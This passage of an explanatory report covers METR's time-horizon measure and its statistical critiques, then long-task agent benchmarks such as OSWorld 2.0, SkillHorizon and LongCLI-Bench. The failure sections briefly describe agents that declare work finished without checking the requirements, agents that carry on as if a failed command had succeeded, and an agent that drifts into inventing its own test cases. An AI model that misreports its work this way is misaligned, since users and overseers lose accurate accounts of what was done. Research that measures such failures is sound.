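The predicted chance of success on a four-hour task is then

p = 1 / (1 + (4/12)^0.595) ≈ 0.66

The same calculation gives the rest of the curve.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The original pair of horizons also predicts a 66% success rate on a four-hour task. The correction therefore lowered the headline number by a sixth but barely changed the prediction for the kind of task METR has many of. Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in predicted success corresponds to a large change in hours.

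### What the number means

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project 16 hours, not to how long the model runs. According to METR, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would be faster.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent draws from METR's curve. Something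 besides length must therefore make some tasks much harder than others for a given model.

Horizons also differ between subjects. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and describes the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human baseline and the type of task. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method hardly works, because the time a task takes people is a weak guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found this for questions about videos.

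### What the curve can't show about failure during a task

The curve can be read, perhaps wrongly, as a record of what happens while an agent works. In 2025 Ord observed that the early data fitted a constant *hazard*, meaning that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute. On this reading, each model would have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Later data fitted better with a hazard that falls as the task goes on, which would suggest that an agent that gets through the first hours is likely to finish.

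Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour, 10% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. The surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, and 19% of the remainder fail in the third. The average hazard falls even though the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao shows that such a mixture can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever β is at most 1, meaning that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

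Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant within each task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, two runs of a four-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of an eight-hour task. Based on Claude Opus 4.6's curve, the chance that both runs succeed should then be 56%. A higher figure would suggest that the hazard rises during the task.

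Even this assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two open models, using an artificial task in which a program could check each step. Doubling the number of requested steps lowered accuracy every time on the steps common to both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause most of the drop for one model and about half for the other. Multiplying an agent's success rates on short tasks may therefore overestimate its success on a long task that contains them.

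### Running out of long tasks

A model's horizon is only well measured if the set contains shorter tasks that the model usually passes and longer tasks that it usually fails. METR enlarged its set for this reason in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR reports that people had been timed on only five of those 31, and that the other 26 lengths are estimates.

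The new tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the 50% horizon fell from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(365 / doubling time in days)

so 131 days means roughly a sevenfold increase and 89 days a seventeenfold one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper.

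Claude Opus 4.6 was released weeks later and already solved some of the hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its 50% horizon. The interval is wide because a model that rarely fails gives METR little evidence of where its success would drop. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original 14.5-hour estimate to something like eight or twenty hours. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cuts the corrected estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

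In May 2026 METR estimated an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also began to warn that its current tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It added only a few tests of its own, among them an open-ended research task and a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT contest.

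Longer tasks would solve part of the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would spend several weeks on a single task. Estimating the times instead is cheaper, but it makes the scale least certain at the task lengths the newest models can handle.

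### The November 2026 update

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. This rate is between the two from *Time Horizon 1.1*, so growth does not appear to have slowed with the longer tasks included.

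Models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

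Models also improved on judgement, though this was measured on a coarser scale. On the evaluation-design task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's staff would actually use. Ratings like these also can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

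The difference is probably due partly to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check the code or the proof. It may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree. Automatic checking makes a task easier both to train on and to put in a benchmark, so a benchmark of automatically graded tasks tends to contain the kind of work on which models improve fastest. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

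### Uneven steps on the scale

METR's curve assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. In a simplified form of their method, the chance of success follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α (alpha) is the model's ability, and f is a spline, a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. The shape of f is fitted to the data, with the constraint that difficulty never falls as time increases. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's method with one slope for all models.

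The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for models. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon through most of this range, and a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did by all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

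The reanalysis mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of values were almost identical. So METR's points may measure ability well even where their labels in minutes are misleading.

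Their more serious concern is that difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond 30 hours. If 50-hour and 500-hour tasks were about equally hard for models, the horizon would rise sharply after a modest improvement. If difficulty rose steeply at 50 hours, the horizon would stall even as models kept improving. METR's November tasks reach into this range, so the same check matters more for them than for the old set.

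METR noted in a March post that very easy tasks can also distort the curve's estimate for very long ones. Models occasionally fail a task that takes a person a minute. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, allowing for such failures makes all of it shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR says that these results mostly fall within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

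### Errors in the human times

The fit treats each task's length as exact, but METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These random errors inflate the horizons of models that solve the tasks listed as longest, because those are disproportionately tasks whose lengths METR overestimated. By adding extra noise to the data and extrapolating back to zero noise, METR estimated that correcting for the errors would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It considers this estimate very uncertain, and for leading models in general it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

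Leaving out failed human attempts causes an error in the other direction. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two give up after eight. METR would record a length of √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours, but a typical person needs longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

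The doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the growth from one model to the next would look the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easier tasks, making recent models' horizons too low relative to those of earlier models. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

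### Limits that METR acknowledges

Better statistics can't correct for which tasks the benchmark includes. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR addressed common misinterpretations in a post on the measure's limitations in METR's *Notes*. METR's guide to time horizons gives three reasons an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate a job. The human times come from people without inside knowledge, the tasks cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

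METR has also measured how much automatic scoring can overstate an agent's ability. It collected AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half. If the same proportion applied to four-hour tasks, the 66% in the worked example would become 33%. However, the agents in that study were older, and they could not revise rejected code, as a person normally could.

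### Work inside companies

Records of how employees use AI offer a different test, because the work is real and nobody chose it for being easy to score. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models completed, without help, 46% of delegated tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. With the slope from the worked example, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would correspond to a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, would succeed on about 70% of METR's tasks of that length.

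In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal results from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 if the METR horizon is that of the best model available on 1 September. Naam puts that model's horizon at 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons come to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks select tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messy.

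The METR figures in this comparison are estimates that Naam derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, because METR had no reliable horizons for such strong models. The estimate of 26.7 hours is well above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR considers measurements with the *Time Horizon 1.1* tasks unreliable. The ratios for the same models are a fairer guide than the larger ratios, which compare one company's everyday use with the best model from any company.

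An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for instance because a file is missing or the request is unclear. Suppose 18% of delegated tasks are like this, at every length. The curve then becomes

p = 0.82 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

With the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon drops from 70 minutes to about a minute and a half, though the model hasn't changed. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection, as well as whether the index is suitable and whether Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. But impossible tasks can't account for the whole gap. In the same example, success on three-hour tasks falls only from about 70% to 57%, which is well above the 46% that OpenAI reports for newer models.

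The figure also depends on which tasks people delegate. The success rate rises if employees keep the hardest work for themselves, and falls if they hand over only what they can't quickly do themselves. As models improve, people tend to trust them with harder work, so a three-hour task in October may be harder for a model than a three-hour task was in March. The success rate could therefore stay constant even though the models have improved.

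The definitions of success and of human time also differ. "Without help" is a strict standard if a single clarifying question counts as help, since an employee given the same request might ask several. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might need two hours for work that would take one of METR's contractors a day. On METR's scale, that would be an eight-hour task, for which the worked example predicts 56%, not far from OpenAI's 46%. Nobody has timed outsiders on OpenAI's tasks, so it isn't known how much of the gap this explains.

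OpenAI's internal data don't clearly show that the 50% horizon is growing slowly. With the slope from the worked example, a rise from 23% to 46% shifts the curve by about 2.5 doublings, or roughly one every three months. A steeper slope of 1 gives about 1.5 doublings, or roughly one every five months. Both estimates are rough, because the mix of tasks may have changed, but they are close to METR's rates. The data are therefore stronger evidence for shorter horizons on real work than for slower growth.

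In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short of the standard for an employee, which supports the first of these points. A company could narrow down the cause by giving a random sample of delegated tasks to both agents and outside professionals, then having reviewers grade the work without knowing who did it. The professionals' success rate would show how many of the tasks were possible, and their completion times would put the results on the same scale as METR's.

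## Comparing results on long tasks with results on short ones

Models nearly always score lower on long tasks than on short ones. This may be because the long task has harder parts, because it has more parts of the same difficulty and so more chances to fail, or because the agent does a part worse in the middle of a long run than it would do that part alone. The drop in score looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes a calculation or an experiment.

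### A constant chance of failure at each step

In the simplest model, the agent has a constant chance ε of making a fatal mistake at each step, so its chance of finishing a task of n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

On the short desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, and agents take about 30 steps per task. Solving 0.835 = (1 − ε)³⁰ gives an ε of 0.6%, or one fatal mistake in about 170 steps. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, gives an average of about 318 tool calls for a task in OSWorld 2.0. The predicted success rate on the long tasks is therefore

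0.835^(318/30) ≈ 0.15

When OSWorld 2.0 was released, the best score on it was 20.6%, also by Claude Opus 4.8. By this calculation, length alone is enough to explain the drop, even if the parts of the long tasks are no harder.

The agreement is partly luck. The two benchmarks have different tasks, and the 318 calls come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. When Claude Opus 4.8 took one action at a time, it averaged about 190 steps, which would give a prediction of 32%, but it scored 18.5%. When it sent actions in batches, it took about 480 steps, which would give a prediction of 6%, but it scored 20.6%. The amount of work in a step also varies. Epoch AI notes that terminal commands and Python scripts can accomplish a lot on the original OSWorld, and one script can replace dozens of clicks.

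Agents can also recover from many mistakes, such as closing the wrong window, though not from others, such as sending the wrong email. The average success rate also hides differences between tasks. Suppose the 83.5% came from an agent that always passes half of the short tasks and passes the other half 67% of the time. If every task became 10.6 times as long, the agent would still pass the first half but almost none of the second, so its predicted success rate would be 51%, not the 15% predicted from the average.

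The model is more useful for showing how a small gain on short tasks can mean a large gain on long ones. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent of any kind at 90.2%. If the top score rose from 90% to 95%, the predicted success rate on tasks 10.6 times as long would rise from 33% to 58%.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its latest scores

OSWorld 2.0, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks that involve desktop programs and 31 websites. The builders host the websites themselves so that every run starts from the same state. In one task the agent submits an expenses claim, and in another it fills in a student visa form. About 70% of the tasks take people more than an hour.

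Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI explains that the binary score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. Fixed programs do most of the grading, and model judges account for about 12% of the score. A simulated user can answer the agent's questions, and a separate audit checks each run for unsafe behaviour.

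The data company Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, publishes the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The table shows some of the leaderboard's scores from early December 2026, with a limit of 500 steps.

| Model | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
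| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The two entries for Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 points, although both are at maximum reasoning effort, and the leaderboard doesn't explain why. They may use different releases of the benchmark. According to Steel.dev, the June and August 2026 releases differ in tasks and grading. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the entries probably also leave out some tasks. Meta's own figure for Muse Spark 1.3, 32.0%, is also lower than the one in the table.

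Together, the two kinds of score suggest how runs fail. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 78% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them about once in a thousand tasks, but it did so in 44% of them. The scores fit better if one fatal mistake spoils every later checkpoint and none of the earlier ones. With a constant chance of such a mistake at each checkpoint, an agent that completes 44% of tasks would have a partial score of about 67%. The same calculation gives 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both estimates are somewhat below the actual scores, but much closer than if checkpoints were independent. This doesn't prove that one mistake ruins the rest, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also make passes and failures cluster.

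Running out of steps explains only some failures. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% with a limit of 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. Snorkel AI reports that the best agents complete almost none of the longest tasks at any of these limits. Those tasks may have harder parts as well as more of them.

### The same parts alone and inside a project

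A tester can separate length from difficulty by running each part of a project alone and then running the whole project. If the parts are independent, the expected success rate on the whole is the product of the rates on the parts. The table shows three possible results for a project with five equally hard parts.

| Success on each part alone | Success on the whole | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
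| 60% | 8% | The parts are hard |
| 90% | 59% | The parts are easy, but there are five chances to fail |
| 90% | 30% | The agent does the parts worse inside the project |

In the last row, the agent's average success rate on a part has fallen from 90% to 79%. To find out why, a tester could start the agent on the fifth part with correct files from the first four, once with an empty history and once with a long one. If the agent did worse with the long history, the amount of text would be a cause. If it did well both times but badly in a normal run, its own earlier mistakes would be the more likely reason.

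*ChainWorld* (2026) applies part of this scheme to the original OSWorld. It joins the short tasks into chains, keeps their graders, and presents the same chain either as one long request or as a series of requests. This removes the main weakness of the 15% calculation, which is that it compares different tasks. In programming, OpenHands' *EvoClaw* reports that agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best scored 38% when each change built on the previous ones. That gap may be partly due to a difference in the tasks.

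The most direct comparison comes from *HandsOffBench* (Chua, December 2026). It consists of 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds and rebuilt in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services. Later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculated values and files, and a run can take thousands of steps. Each project has 195 grading criteria on average.

The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness completed any of the 32 projects. This result adds little to the subtask scores, because if each subtask had a 38.5% chance of success, a project with only five independent subtasks would have less than a 1% chance of being completed. Zero successes in 32 projects is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

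Chua then ran some of the same subtasks separately, with identical scoring criteria, and found that agents did substantially worse on them inside a project than on their own. Because the subtasks were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. Agents may have received wrong inputs from earlier stages, had a crowded context history, or stopped before they reached the later subtasks.

### Workloads from 64,000 to a million tokens

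In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change as a business task grows. They wrote procedures for seven areas, including finance, equipment maintenance, logistics and manufacturing, and had a program combine them into 1,050 tasks. Larger tasks have more pieces, and more of them use the results of earlier ones. They defined a task's workload as the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a reference program that completes it. The largest tasks have a nominal workload of a million tokens, 16 times that of the smallest.

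The last column of the table applies the constant-failure model to their results by raising the success rate on the smallest tasks to the power of 16.

| Model | Smallest tasks completed | Largest tasks completed | Prediction for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 1% |
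| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | Under 0.1% |

Every model did better than the prediction. The more likely explanation is that the averages combine areas with very different completion rates, though the agents might instead have become more reliable as the work went on. Grok 4.6 completed 83% of the largest tasks in logistics and 70% in maintenance, but none in research or manufacturing.

Results for individual areas show two patterns. In finance, GPT-5.6 Sol met 94% of the individual goals in the smallest tasks and 86% in the largest, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 67% to zero. A constant failure rate throughout a task predicts 0.2% for the largest tasks, so having more chances to fail is enough to explain the zero. In maintenance, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 97% of the smallest tasks. The same assumption predicts 58% for the largest, but it completed none of them and met only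 5% of their goals, compared with 99% in the smallest. In the largest maintenance tasks, the agent failed at most of the work, including kinds of work it could do in smaller tasks.

Agents also became worse at repairing their mistakes as tasks grew. After failing a check on a goal, they passed it within seven more checks 88% of the time in the smallest tasks and 73% in the largest. Over a long run, this difference can have a large effect. If an agent made a mistake at 5% of steps and recovered from 88% of those mistakes, 0.6% of steps would be fatal, as in the OSWorld calculation, and the agent would have a 15% chance of getting through 318 steps. With 73% recovery, the chance would be about 1%.

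The tasks don't completely isolate the effect of length. Larger tasks also have more links between pieces and more updates that outdate earlier results, so the work is harder to coordinate even if each procedure is the same.

### The Long-Horizon Task Mirage

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang and colleagues deliberately lengthen tasks and study how the failures change. They measure length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, and call this the *intrinsic horizon*, H\*.

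They increase H\* in two ways. *Depth extension* inserts necessary steps into an existing task. Each level adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filters to a database task. *Breadth extension*, which they consider better suited to websites and simulated robots, joins independent tasks together:

H\* = H₁\* + H₂\* + … + H_s\* + extra

Here s is the number of tasks joined, and "extra" is the work of keeping them from interfering with one another. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes may have to check that it didn't knock over a cylinder it needs next.

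Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks got longer, success usually held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. If the chance of failure were constant, the largest drop would come first. For example, an agent that passes each level 90% of the time has success rates of 90%, 81%, 73% and 66%. The slow start and later sharp drop suggest that the chance of failing each level rises as tasks get longer.

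How soon performance drops depends on the domain. Agents on websites failed after very few extensions, and robot tasks also became much harder with each one, while operating-system and database agents lasted longer. But the extensions differ in size. Each one on a website adds a complete task, while one in an operating system may add a single permission check, so the results don't show that websites are harder per action.

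### A classification of failures

Wang and colleagues sort failures into seven types, and one run can have several. Four of these occur in short tasks too:

- *Environment*: a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent carries on as if it had worked.
- *Instruction*: a robot has to put a block in the bowl that doesn't match its colour, and it chooses the matching one.
- *False assumption*: an agent assumes that every database table records a creation date.
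- *Planning*: an agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data.

The other three types of failure occur mainly in long tasks. An agent may overlook an instruction that is still in its history, build on an earlier error, or lose information that no longer fits in its context window. Wang and colleagues found that planning and memory failures made up a growing share of all failures as tasks got longer. They conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that agents need better ways to check plans and retain constraints.

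A language model labeled most of the failures by type. On 40 failed runs, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, while the model agreed with one expert at 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The share of failures of each type might therefore have been different if the researchers had checked the model against someone else. The published success curves are for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so newer models may have a different mix of failures.

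### Four common failures in long runs

*Lost state* means that the agent no longer uses something it knew earlier. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent shopping online sets a filter for new goods and, after a lot of browsing, puts a refurbished item in the basket. The instruction was still in the text the model received. In another, an agent scrolls through a list of contributors to a software project until the first entries drop out of its context window. Finding the relevant text also gets harder as a run grows. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) used a model to judge which earlier steps an agent needed at each point, and the share of steps judged relevant fell from 33% to 14%.

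Agents do measurably worse when their history is summarised, but they can make up much of the difference. In *SkillHorizon*, work that depended on an earlier result passed its first check 84.5% of the time when the result was still in the context and 77.2% when it wasn't. After further attempts, the gap shrank to about two points.

*Early errors carried forward* are hard to spot because every later step may be correct. For example, a database agent might build a table without excluding deleted records, and every total it calculates from that table would then be too high. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in their social-media tasks. Agents ran a supplied script successfully, but the next stage sometimes rejected the output because it relied on the wrong historical source or ignored current limits. The rejection rate was 3.4% in the smallest tasks and 16.5% in the largest.

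An agent makes a *premature claim of completion* when it treats part of the work as the whole. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of agents that divide programming work among helpers, describes lead agents that declared a project finished without checking all its requirements. Stopping early becomes more common as tasks grow. In *SkillHorizon*, some agents submitted a final answer with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of their tool calls left. Such cases rose from 2.4% to 54.0% of the failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer. Some of these agents may have known they were giving up, so these cases may not all be false claims of success.

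*Drift from the goal* can affect an agent that still remembers its instructions. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a 20-hour run in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to reproduce the behaviour of a program named delta. After six hours, its version matched the original on all 34 examples the model had received. The model then began to invent test cases. In the last six hours, it spent 79% of its rounds of editing and testing on these cases, compared with 0.3% in the first six.

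This work barely improved the program's score on the hidden tests, which rose from 706 of 949 at ten and a half hours to 714 at the end. A team of agents passed 143 of the remaining 235 in a separate run of a little over four hours, so many of them were achievable. The harness summarised the long run's history 15 times, and every summary identified the exact case the agent was working on. The agent had kept track of its work, but it was pursuing a goal that no longer had much to do with the task.

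### Where in a run failures begin

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how far programming agents get before they fail. Its 20 tasks come from a pool of 958 university assignments and 50 real workflows, and were chosen because they were complex and an existing agent couldn't easily do them. On average, they involve more than 15,000 lines of code and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes. One set of tests checks whether the agent met the new requirements, and another checks whether it broke features that already worked.

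Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the highest success rate, 16.7%, over three runs per task. Agents with commercial models passed fewer than 30% of the checks for new requirements in 38% to 52% of runs, and agents with open models did so in 58% to 65%. Feng and colleagues conclude that critical failures often come early.

However, a constant chance of failure at each point in the task would produce much the same distribution for the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 met all the new requirements in 20% of runs. If the checks come in order and one failure blocks all the later ones, the chance of getting 30% of the way is 0.2^0.3, or 62%, so 38% of runs would fail before then. The table compares the rest of the distribution.

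| Share of the new requirements met | Claude Opus 4.6 | Constant failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 38.3% | 38% |
| 30% to under 60% | 20.0% | 24% |
| 60% to under 80% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 80% to under 100% | 11.7% | 8% |
| All | 20.0% | 20% |

Many runs end early simply because every run has to pass through the early steps. The open models fail early more often than a constant failure rate would predict. DeepSeek-V3.1 met all the requirements in 12% of runs, so at a constant rate 47% of its runs would have passed fewer than 30% of the checks, but 65% did. These calculations treat the share of checks passed as progress through the task, but a late mistake that stops a program from starting would also fail nearly every check.

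Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and seldom found simple coding errors. Agents repeated a command after superficial changes, blamed the code for problems with the computer's set-up, or broke existing features while adding new ones. Giving the agents a human-written plan without any code raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 16.7% to 58.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 15.0% to 41.7%. So the agents could do many parts of the tasks, and much of their difficulty was in organising them. But the plan may also have contained hints about how to solve the parts, so better organisation may not explain the whole gain.

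Letting the agent try again with the test results worked almost as well as having it work from a plan, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 55.0%, but took nearly three times as long. Single runs by the commercial agents averaged 9 to 18 minutes on tasks that would take an expert about 17 hours. Agents work faster than people, but the short runs are also consistent with the evidence that agents stop too soon.

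### How long the results stay current

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly after its release in June 2026. Claude Opus 5's lower score was almost 11 points above the original best of 20.6%. Anthropic reports partial scores of 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, in a comparison that Steel.dev reproduces. Anthropic also reports a binary score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it modified the tasks and grading for that run.

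The constant-failure model helps explain such fast gains. Halving the chance of a fatal mistake would raise a short-task score from 83.5% to only 91%, but it would raise the predicted score on tasks 10.6 times as long from 15% to 38%. Other long benchmarks have also changed quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) followed the original after three months, though the best model in the first version had passed only 28% of the tasks. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to handle tasks four times as long as they can today in about seven months.

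Much of the evidence about how models fail on long tasks comes from models that are no longer the best. The newest models tested in *LongCLI-Bench* are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and *SkillHorizon* includes no Claude or GPT-6 models. Neither leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 has results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Neon. Steel.dev lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2%, but these are partial scores on a subset of tasks that don't need the internet.

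The newest models do have scores on some other long tests. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on Agents' Last Exam with 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranks second with 46.9%. Snorkel AI lists this benchmark of long professional workflows alongside *OSWorld 2.0*.

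## Comparing long interactive tasks with physics tasks

The phrase "physics task" covers at least four kinds of test, which demand very different things from a model.

| Kind of task | Sample item | Does the model act? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging or predicting events in a video | A ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen lifts to show nothing there. Is this possible? | No |
| Solving written problems | At what temperature does a material with this atomic structure lose its magnetism? | No |
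| Discovering a law | Choose masses and distances, read the forces and find the formula | Yes, in a simulation |
| Acting on objects | Put the laptop on the desk, fetch a cup of coffee and switch on the lamp | Yes, in a simulation or with a robot |

### Watching videos and solving written problems

*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests whether video models can tell possible events from impossible ones in virtual scenes. It covers four principles that children grasp early: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and don't pass through each other.

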